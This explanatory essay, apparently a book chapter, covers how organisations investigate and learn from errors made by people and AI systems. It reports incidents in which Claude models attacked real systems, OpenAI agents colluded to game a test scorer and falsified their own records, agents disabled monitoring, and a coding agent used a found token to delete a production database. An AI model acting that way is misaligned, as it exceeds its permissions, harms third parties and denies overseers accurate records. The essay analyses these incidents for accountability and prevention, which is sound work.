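One of its examples is a US healthcare model that helped decide which patients should receive extra care. The model used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Because of inequalities in American healthcare, Black patients spend less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would produce it. A test of whether the model handled cost data correctly would have found nothing wrong. The program in the benefits office has the same kind of fault, because it correctly carries out the wrong calculation.

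Kroll and colleagues criticise AI developers for concentrating on the model and relying on better training, benchmarks and filters. Citing the researcher Roel Dobbe, they argue that many of these methods confuse safety with better performance and end up passing responsibility to front-line developers and users.

This approach has weaknesses too. Every cause has an earlier cause, so an investigator could keep going indefinitely, and a busy office needs a rule for when to stop. It could reasonably continue until it finds something it can change to prevent a whole group of related errors. In Wu's scheme, this is usually the amplifier. Much of the evidence also comes from disasters such as the Challenger explosion, where people looking back could find warnings, rushed work and poor communication, but organisations that never had a disaster may have had just as much of all three.

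An inquiry can stop at "the model hallucinated" much as it can stop at "human error". A model hallucinates when it produces fluent statements that have no basis in fact. Wu found four incidents of fabrication and concluded that, in those involving a model, the model had behaved as its training would lead one to expect. The fault lay in what the system had given it to read, which included error messages. If Wu had recorded a hallucination and switched to another model, the new model would have received the same messages. In one of the four incidents, no model invented anything. A weekly review had failed, and a simple backup script filled the gap with leftover headings and recorded the model as the author.

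Organisations have long blamed errors on users. *Unsafe at any AUC* takes its title from Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the car industry for habitually blaming crashes on reckless drivers. Some of those drivers no doubt were reckless, but that explanation gave manufacturers no reason to examine their cars. Similarly, if a benefits claimant enters weekly wages in a box meant for monthly ones, calling this user error is accurate but gives the organisation no reason to change the form.

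### What people and machines leave behind

The evidence available to investigators depends on who or what made the error. If a clerk made the refusal in May, an investigator can ask her about it. She may remember that the two payslips looked odd and that she had 40 other files to finish, which nobody would have written down. But her memory will fade. Now that she knows the decision was wrong, she may sincerely remember doubts she never had, or hide doubts she did have because she fears for her job.

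The investigator can't retest the clerk as she was before the decision, but can give the same file to ten other clerks without telling them what happened. If eight of them also refuse the claim, the guidance is a more likely cause than anything about the first clerk.

Fixed-rule software is much easier to examine. An investigator can rerun a refused claim, get the same refusal, and then change one detail at a time until the answer changes. This may identify the rule within minutes, although only people or documents can explain why somebody wrote it. An investigator can run the same kind of experiment on a trained model, but it reveals only a pattern in the model's decisions.

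An AI agent takes many steps, each depending on what it found in the previous ones. Most agents leave a transcript that lists their actions and what each tool returned. The transcript often includes a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. To rerun one of the agent's decisions fairly, an investigator has to restore everything as it was at that moment and repeat the run several times, because the agent may act differently each time.

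### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this idea into a test of how well AI models can diagnose an agent's failure. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents handle tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. They then collected 62 failures that happened consistently and not by bad luck. For each failure, the test works as follows:

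1. A second model reads the complete transcript. It knows that the run failed, but not why.
2. It names one step and proposes one action to replace what the agent did there.
3. The software restores the simulation to the moment before that step. It does this by repeating all the earlier actions and checking that each gives exactly the same result as before.
4. The software carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone to the end. This happens five times.
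5. The software returns to the same moment and lets the agent continue five more times with its original action.

Canale and Soulis call the fifth step a placebo. It is necessary because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try with no help. They replayed failed runs from steps picked at random, with nothing changed, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis could appear to repair more than a quarter of failures. The score is therefore a difference:

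causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In one of the 62 cases, the agent had worked out a customer's compensation but sent an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models tested proposed a different email. With seven of those emails, the agent succeeded in all five runs, compared with one in five using its original email, so each of those seven diagnoses scored 80 percentage points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed every time, compared with three successes in five runs without the change, so that diagnosis scored minus 60. Someone who read the diagnoses without testing them might have found this one as convincing as the others.

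Over all 62 failures, the best model scored 51 points and the worst 32. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and there were five failures that no model repaired. Diagnoses also varied between attempts. When Canale and Soulis ran one model twice on the same failures, it picked the same step 74% of the time.

Replay shows where a different action would have rescued the run, which may not be where the problem began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund would rescue the run. In the benefits office, replacing the refusal with an approval would correct the decision in May but reveal nothing about the calendar month. An investigator still has to ask why the agent had the wrong information, or why nobody had told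 it which policy was current.

Hindsight is another limitation. In a second test, models watched runs as they unfolded, without knowing which would fail, and could step in once. Of the four models that took both tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards but only 31 when it had to prevent them. The other three showed no clear difference. Human investigators also know the outcome, so a mistake that looks obvious to them may not have been obvious to the person who made it.

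These results come from small agents in one artificial environment, and a single agent model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Outside a simulation, exact replay is often impossible. For example, an office can restore its own database, but it can't take back a letter that a claimant has already read.

### Why an agent's explanation is not testimony

When an incident cannot be replayed, asking the agent why it acted as it did is a risky substitute. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) shows the risk. During cybersecurity tests, some of Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic initially regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude seemed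 to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The main evidence for this belief was that Claude regularly referred to the internet as simulated in its chain of thought.

In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had since examined three of the incidents more closely and were most concerned about the one involving a model called Claude Mythos 5.

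They began by showing separate copies of this model the results its tools had returned, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to have come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real during the incident. It could evidently interpret this evidence correctly, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

The researchers then reran the model from points in the transcript after editing what it had just seen. At one such point, when given stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model said that they might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. Yet it went ahead with actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs either way, which suggests that its stated belief was not guiding its behaviour. Only an explicit statement that the system was real made it abandon the planned action every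 time, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

They also interrupted the transcript to ask the model whether its actions might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they told it that its answer was a private note the operators would not read.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone. The experiments also have limitations. When the researchers let an edited run continue for several steps, another Claude model simulated the outside world's responses, and AI models classified many of the results. Anthropic still has the most confidence in reading the chain of thought and asking follow-up questions, because researchers have the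 most experience with those methods.

People make excuses too, and a clerk's explanation of an error may be no more accurate than Claude's. But the clerk has memories of the day that are separate from the case file, while a copy of a model questioned afterwards has only the transcript, including any justifications the model wrote at the time. However, an investigator can ask the model the same question hundreds of times, from the same point in the transcript and in different words, without earlier answers influencing later ones. Its answers are therefore useful as experimental data, although they are not testimony.

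A chain of thought can mislead automatic monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic also cautions that a model's chain of thought does not always include all of its reasoning.

The July explanation was partly right. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet. But "misconfiguration" is the sort of cause that someone who distrusts "human error" as an explanation would look for. An investigation of the wider system has to examine the model closely too, and stopping at misconfiguration would have left the model's behaviour unexamined.

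Anthropic was also slow to notice some of what had happened. For its July report, an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff came across those runs and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It could not identify a single root cause in the model's training. Anthropic was investigating its own product, so it matters that it has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

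### Outside investigators at OpenAI

METR staff had already taken part in an investigation at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, report what they learned in six days at the company. OpenAI did not pay them for the assessment.

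They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have aimed mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' chains of thought showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical.

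The design of the test contributed too. An estimated 30% to 40% of its targets were impossible to break in the way the instructions required, and agents with an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough computing budget to run for days. A full inquiry would have to consider both these conditions and the agents that knowingly broke the test's rules.

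OpenAI had considerable control over the investigation. It set the period covered, which excluded some earlier events in training and a later part of the intrusion into its own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One removal they noted concerned how the main model had been trained and used.

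METR has said that a full investigation should examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks this could take weeks or months. The August investigation was much narrower. It established a good deal about what happened but less about why the models were inclined to behave that way. In its pipeline investigations, by contrast, the NTSB also examined the companies' safety programmes and regulators.

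The records also caused difficulties. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators later received a broader set of 1,196 and substantially revised their report. They estimate that this set covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main week. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

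No team could have read all this material in six days, so AI agents did much of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators did not notice any deliberate deception, but were not confident that they would have detected it. They thought that a careful person with enough time would have done the work better.

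Logs are supposed to be the main advantage of investigating a machine rather than a person. To keep that advantage, an organisation should record its agents' actions from outside the environment they run in, so that the agents cannot alter the record. It should also have people read a random sample of the transcripts in full, because a summary written by another model can repeat the agent's faulty justifications for its actions.

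## Deciding who answers for an error

An organisation that knows what contributed to an error must still decide who is accountable for it. Accountability is a person's or organisation's duty to explain what happened and to face consequences or put the error right. After the wrongful refusal in May, the benefits office could explain its decision to the claimant, pay her what it owes, and give the clerk a written warning. It could also do any one of these without the others, and some would help it learn more than others.

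### Explaining, repairing and punishing

Organisations probably learn most from having to explain an error, because they must then collect information they would otherwise not have. At the space research centre, engineers reflected on a failure when a senior colleague asked them to. But the explanation has to reach someone who can ask further questions and change something. If the office only writes to the claimant that "a system error" occurred, nobody has had to find out whether it will happen again in July.

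Having to put an error right gives an organisation a reason to act on what it finds, as long as enough victims come forward. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, a US health insurer, by families of patients who had died. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the alleged figures were right, about 900 of every 1,000 denials would be wrong, but fewer than ten patients would appeal. An insurer that had to pay only the patients who appealed would have little financial reason to fix the tool.

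The case for punishment as an aid to learning is weaker. Punishment may deter people from taking risks they know to be unacceptable, but nobody decides to make a slip, and Edmondson's hospital study suggests that staff who fear punishment report fewer errors. Fear can also stop people who build and run software from reporting errors. An engineer who discovers that her code has wrongly refused hundreds of claimants has much the same reason to keep quiet as a nurse who gave the wrong drug.

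Many software companies hold blameless reviews, in which they examine how conditions produced an incident without looking for someone to punish. Everyone involved still has to explain what they did, but they can speak more frankly.

### Just culture

A blameless review gives managers no guidance on what to do about someone who knowingly put others in danger. Just culture, an approach used in aviation and health care, is meant to provide it. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described it as an atmosphere in which people trust that they can report errors but also know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

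David Marx, who helped to bring the idea into American hospitals, distinguishes honest mistakes, risky choices and recklessness. A clerk who misreads the date on a payslip has made an honest mistake, and the office should support the clerk and look for a better procedure. Someone makes a risky choice when they don't see the danger or wrongly think it is justified. If a clerk stops telephoning claimants to meet a daily target, for example, the office should coach the clerk and reconsider the target. Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk, such as by refusing a pile of claims without reading them. It calls for discipline, even if every refusal is correct.

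Reason also recommended a substitution test, which checks whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. An investigator can run this test by giving the May claim to ten other clerks, which also helps to find the cause. If most of them refuse it too, disciplining the first clerk would be unfair.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker makes the main objection in *Just Culture* (2007). He argues that somebody has to draw the line between a mistake and recklessness, because the act itself does not determine it. They usually do so after learning how badly things turned out, and it matters a great deal who has the authority to decide. The manager who set the daily target has an interest in calling the clerk reckless, because the alternative is to blame the target. The decision will always depend on someone's judgement, but an organisation can reduce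 this problem by deciding in advance who will judge, including people who do the same job, and excluding anyone whose own decisions are in question.

Just culture is also difficult to apply to machines, since its categories depend on what a person knew about the risk, and a fixed-rule program has no such knowledge. An AI agent may write that it understands a risk, but Anthropic's experiments showed that such statements can be a poor guide to its actions. The people who build and run the system can still be assessed in the usual way. A developer who failed to foresee the two paydays made an honest mistake, while a manager who kept the program running after a hundred successful appeals made at best a risky choice.

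### When blame fits nobody, or lands on the nearest person

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways neither could have predicted. If it causes harm, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

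Madeleine Clare Elish describes almost the opposite failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over the technology absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew mishandled the aircraft until it stalled. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

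One decision at the benefits office could lead to both failures. Suppose a trained model recommends refusals and a clerk has two minutes to approve each one. After a wrongful refusal, the developer says nobody could have predicted this output, and the office warns the clerk whose name is on the letter. The office would learn very little, because the developer has explained nothing and the clerk can't change the model.

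The usual reply to Matthias is that people can answer for a system without controlling each of its outputs, because they choose whether to use it, how to test it, what it may do unsupervised and how its victims can appeal. Killoran and Park point out that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every cause either, yet people are still held responsible for their decisions about design and use. They argue that existing law covers developers through product liability, deployers through negligence, and users through their own contribution to the harm.

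In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this argument without needing to decide whether anyone could have predicted the chatbot's answer.

This reply is more convincing about explanation and repair than about blame. Perhaps nobody deserves moral blame for a particular output, but a legislature can still require a company to explain it and to compensate the victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, for example, counts software as a product, so a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect without having been at fault. Legislators chose to cover injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses, so the directive also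 leaves a gap and would not help a claimant who had lost her benefits.

Contracts can also make one organisation pay for errors that another is better placed to prevent. If the benefits office agrees to pay the whole cost of wrongful refusals, the developer has less reason to retrain the model, even though it may be the only party able to do so. A better contract would require the developer to help investigate errors and to pay for those that come from the model.

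### Experiments on blame

Staff and customers have their own sense of who deserves blame, whatever the law says. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, tested how this changes when an algorithm makes the error. They analysed answers from 709 people who had each read about a man wrongly rejected for a job or a mortgage. Some read that a person had made the decision, and others that an algorithm had. Participants then rated their reactions on scales from 1 to 5.

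| Reaction | Person made the error | Algorithm made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the error | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Felt negative emotions about the consequences | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blamed the decision maker | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Forgave the decision maker | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| Held the decision maker accountable | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Wanted the person trained or the algorithm improved | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Wanted to fire the person or stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |
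| Thought nothing could be done | 2.12 | 1.70 |

All these differences were statistically significant, though those in acceptance and emotion were small. People disliked the algorithm's error more and forgave it less, but they also blamed the algorithm less. The pattern was almost the same for jobs and mortgages, and for mild and severe consequences.

The results are fairly encouraging for anyone who fears that less blame means less learning. Participants were more inclined to demand improvement from the algorithm and less inclined to think that nothing could be done. The comparison between firing and switching off is less informative, since firing someone takes away their income. (Whether people are right to stop relying on an algorithm after an error is a separate matter.)

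Renier and colleagues asked only how much participants blamed the decision maker, so participants may have shifted the remaining blame to the developer or the company, or may have assigned less blame overall. They were about equally willing to keep using the company in both conditions, so there is no sign that they held it more responsible for an algorithm's error. Participants were also outsiders reading a short story, and a manager whose department chose the software might react differently.

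In many workplaces a person and an AI system reach a decision together. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four online experiments with about 1,800 participants in total, who read about a two-member team that made a harmful mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was a person, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. In some versions, participants imagined being a member of the team. The story did not show which member had caused the mistake. Participants used a slider to divide 100 points of responsibility between the two.

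When people divided 100 points of responsibility between the two members of a team, they gave the human between 7 and 14 more points if the other member was an AI system. In one experiment, people who imagined being on the team gave themselves about 59 points when they worked with an AI and 48 when they worked with a colleague. In another, they gave themselves 48 and 41, so they still put slightly more than half the responsibility on the AI. One reason seems to be that people think an AI has less freedom to act differently. This explanation accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that tested it.

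This looks like a moral crumple zone that people enter voluntarily. However, the experiments used imaginary cases, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. The slider also covered only the two team members, so participants could not assign responsibility to the bank that paired them or the company that built the AI. An incident form with only two boxes, "staff error" and "system error", would restrict people in the same way. An employee's ready admission of fault can end an inquiry too early, just as the phrase "human error" can, so an investigator should check it like any other account.

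Killoran and Park are concerned with the public, who often blame the AI itself. Scholars have usually called this scapegoating, because "the algorithm made the decision" can shield the executives and engineers who chose, built and deployed it. Killoran and Park accept that danger and agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible. But they argue that organisations should treat such blame as evidence of what went wrong, and they sort it into three kinds:

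- Ignorance, as when people say they don't know how the system works, which suggests that the organisation has explained it badly.
- Diminished control, as when people say they could not change what the system had decided, which suggests that it has taken too much authority away from staff or customers.
- Condemnation, as when people say the system should never have been allowed to do something, which suggests that it has crossed a moral boundary.

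If a claimant complained that she had explained her paydays to three clerks and none of them could override the program, the office would have reason to check its appeals process. Killoran and Park were writing an opinion article, though, and did not test whether the three kinds of complaint reliably point to the right fault. People can be wrong about what caused an error, and those who never learn that an algorithm was involved will not complain about it.

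### A deleted database and four companies

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use to manage their bookings. At least four companies had some control over what happened: PocketOS; Cursor, which made the coding tool; Anthropic, which developed the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6; and Railway, which hosted the data.

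PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, using an API token it had found in an unrelated file. An API token is a kind of password that lets one program give instructions to another. Crane had created this one to manage web domains and says he did not know it could also delete data. Railway's system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation, and the whole process took nine seconds.

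The backups seemed to be gone too, and the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. His customers had no record of who was arriving to collect cars, so he spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that had not worked, and Railway for giving tokens excessive power, deleting data instantly and keeping backups in the same volume as the data. He said he had contacted lawyers. He demanded that agents be unable to confirm destructive actions by themselves, and that customers be able to limit what each token can do. His list of necessary changes was addressed to the industry and did not include moving credentials out of files an agent can read or keeping a recent backup with another provider, both of which PocketOS could have done.

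Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permissions. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Cooper also acknowledged the agent had used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Railway had kept separate disaster backups, and Cooper said it restored the data within 30 minutes of his conversation with Crane.

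Four days after the deletion, Railway published a fuller explanation by Abdelwahab, one of its engineers, titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that every token had full access, but Abdelwahab says customers could already create narrower ones. He concedes that Railway's process did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. He also says that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it. Customers using the API had no such protection until that week.

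| Company | What it controlled | What it said | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the customer | The files and credentials within the agent's reach, and any backups kept elsewhere | Cursor and Railway had failed, and it had not known how powerful the token was | Restored its service, but its public account of the incident listed no changes to its own practices |
| Cursor, the tool maker | The tool's instructions to the model, and its checks on the agent's commands | No statement found by late April | No change found by late April |
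| Anthropic, the model developer | The model's training | No statement found by late April | No change found by late April |
| Railway, the hosting provider | What a token could do, how fast a deletion took effect, and where backups were stored | A customer's AI had gone rogue, but Railway's API had lacked a safeguard and its token process was unclear | Delayed API deletions and the deletion of backups by 48 hours, and promised to review how customers choose tokens |

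The entries for Cursor and Anthropic are based on Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no response from either company when it published the article, but either may have responded later. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on a later interview with Crane, says that he demonstrated the changes he had made but does not describe them.

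The clearest change is Railway's new delay, which Railway (2026) confirmed in a product update on 1 May, giving this kind of incident as the reason. It applies to every customer who deletes a volume through the API, and protects them from mistakes by tired engineers as well as by agents. Cooper said the improvements under discussion were already in development, so the incident may have sped some of them up rather than prompted them. Public blame may also have helped, since millions of people had seen Crane's post. But Crane blamed Cursor just as publicly and apparently got no answer in those first days.

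Records of the incident assign responsibility differently. The OECD's AI-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page lists the founder as the deployer. Both descriptions are defensible, but someone who read only the first might not think to check who had left the token in the file.

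Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane presented this as a written confession. ServiceNow more sensibly warns against treating it as evidence of why the agent acted. The reply is still useful for the rule it quoted, which prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so an investigator would want to know whether the agent had any rule that clearly covered the deletion, and why nothing outside the model enforced one.

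ServiceNow concludes that the architecture was to blame and the model did not fail. That conclusion goes too far, and it suits ServiceNow, which sells a product for controlling AI agents. Better permissions would have prevented the loss, but someone still has to explain why the model looked for a credential it had not been given and used it to delete something without being asked. Cursor and Anthropic were better placed than PocketOS or Railway to investigate that.

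Just culture gives a reasonable way to judge Crane's part. Leaving the token in a file was an honest mistake if he had no reason to think it dangerous, and a risky choice if he knew it could do serious damage but expected the agent to leave it alone. He says he did not know, and Railway's admission that its process was unclear makes this more believable. In either case, the remedy is to move the token and limit its permissions.

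### California's suit against OpenAI

The companies in the PocketOS case could choose how much to explain, but a court can require more. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over several incidents, including its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from them. It also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations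 differently, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than penalties of that size.

OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has published a technical report and an independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. None of the allegations has yet been tested at trial.

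One argument for litigation is that it can uncover information that organisations have not disclosed. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the official inquiry revealed incidents that voluntary reporting had not. The attorney general can also pursue questions that OpenAI left out of the investigation by METR and Redwood Research, whose scope it had helped to set. But legal powers do not guarantee an explanation. Smalley quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages.

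There is less evidence that the suit has changed how OpenAI works. The company described stronger isolation and monitoring in a report on 26 August, before Bonta announced his investigation in September. The suit cannot have caused those changes, although the prospect of legal trouble may have encouraged them. Political pressure also came from a coalition of 15 states, which demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

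The risk is that companies will disclose less. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own publications against the company. In one, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In another, its researchers found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another laboratory could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them.

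But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of saying too little, so silence carries a legal risk as well. If the state wins because OpenAI published evidence of danger, other AI companies will have a reason to publish less. They will have a reason to report incidents promptly and act on them if the state wins because OpenAI concealed incidents or ignored warnings.

Lawmakers can reduce the conflict by protecting some explanations from use in court. In the United States, people suing for damages after an accident cannot use the NTSB's report on the probable cause as evidence, though their lawyers can gather the facts independently. Victims can still seek compensation, and investigators can publish their conclusions without deciding who should pay.

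Experience in medicine also suggests that admitting errors need not lead to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the rate of new claims then fell by about a third, and the rate of lawsuits by about two thirds. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been falling across Michigan in its later years. The health system also employed its doctors and ran its own insurance, so it could investigate, apologise and pay without first negotiating with other companies.

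## Changing the procedure or the system and checking that it worked

Deciding who is accountable for an error does not prevent it from happening again, so the organisation also has to make a corrective change and check that it worked. A corrective change is any change to a procedure, permission, design or model that should prevent the error. The check is easy to skip because serious errors are usually rare, so a month without one looks like success even if the change had no effect.

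### What an organisation can change

If a clerk made the error, the benefits office can retrain the clerk, write a new rule or checklist, have a second person check certain decisions, or redesign the task. For example, a new form might ask for the claimant's wages and pay frequency and calculate the monthly average automatically, so the clerk no longer has to remember that four-weekly pay is a special case.

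If an automated system made the error, some of the options are much faster. The office can add a written instruction, such as one telling an AI agent to look up pay frequency before it decides. It can install a filter, a separate program that checks decisions and blocks some, such as every refusal of someone with two payslips in one month. It can also let the agent draft refusals but not send them, ask the developer to retrain the model or rewrite the code, or stop using the system for some or all of its work.

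The times in this table are rough, and they assume an office of moderate size.

| Change | How fast | How far it reaches | What it can break | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining staff | Days to months | The people who attend, until they forget or leave | Time for casework, and judgement in cases where the lesson doesn't apply | The office |
| Rule or checklist | Hours to write, weeks to become a habit | Everyone who reads and follows it | Older rules that it contradicts | The office |
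| Second check | Days, if staff are free | The decisions chosen for checking | Speed, and the first clerk's care if someone else will look anyway | The office |
| Redesigned task | Weeks to months | Everyone who uses the new form or tool, including new staff | Cases the designer did not foresee | The office, often with a supplier |
| Written instruction to a model | Minutes | Every copy that receives it, although a model may not always follow it | Other decisions, if the model applies it too widely | Deployer or developer |
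| Filter | Hours to weeks | Every decision that passes through it | Correct decisions that resemble the error | Deployer or developer |
| Narrower permissions | Minutes to hours | Every action the permission covers, whatever the cause of the error | Useful work that needed the permission | Deployer, or the company that runs the tool |
| Retrained model or rewritten code | Days to months | Every copy that receives the new version | Decisions the old version got right | Usually the developer |
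| Withdrawal | Minutes to days | All the work the system no longer does | The service, if staff cannot take over | Deployer, developer or regulator |

Second checks, narrower permissions and withdrawal can limit the harm before anyone knows the cause, so they make good first responses. But they don't correct the fault. An agent that can no longer send refusals will still miscalculate incomes, and a tired supervisor may approve the refusals it drafts.

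Organisations tend to choose from a small part of this table. Paradies (2025) writes in *AI Mistakes* that they most often respond to human error with discipline, training and new procedures, and to AI errors by retraining the model, adjusting its data or adding rules. He argues that such fixes often treat the symptom, and that an error is likely to recur if preventing it relies on training and rules. He gives no figures, and his company sells courses in root cause analysis, but his reasoning is sound for people. A clerk has to remember her training at the right moment, whereas the redesigned form does the conversion even when she is exhausted.

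The same ranking doesn't fully apply to software. A fixed-rule program applies a new rule every time, so the rule's strength depends on whether it was written correctly. An instruction to a language model is closer to an instruction to a clerk, because the model may overlook it or interpret it too narrowly. Permissions don't have this weakness. For example, the delay on deletions that Railway added after the loss of the PocketOS database works whether or not an agent follows its instructions.

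### One correction for 10,000 decisions

The argument that automated errors can teach an organisation more than human errors can is mainly about scale. Suppose the office has 50 clerks who each decide 200 cases a month. One of them misreads a rule that affects 2% of cases, and gets four cases wrong. If a program with the same misreading decided all 10,000 cases instead, it would get 200 wrong. That is 50 times as many errors in a month, but correcting the program once would stop all of them.

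The larger number of wrong refusals also makes the fault easier to notice. If each wrongly refused claimant has a 5% chance of appealing, and they decide independently, there is an 81% chance that nobody appeals against the clerk's four refusals. The program's 200 refusals would produce ten appeals on average, and the chance of no appeals is less than 1 in 20,000. Someone who reviews ten appeals together may also see what they have in common.

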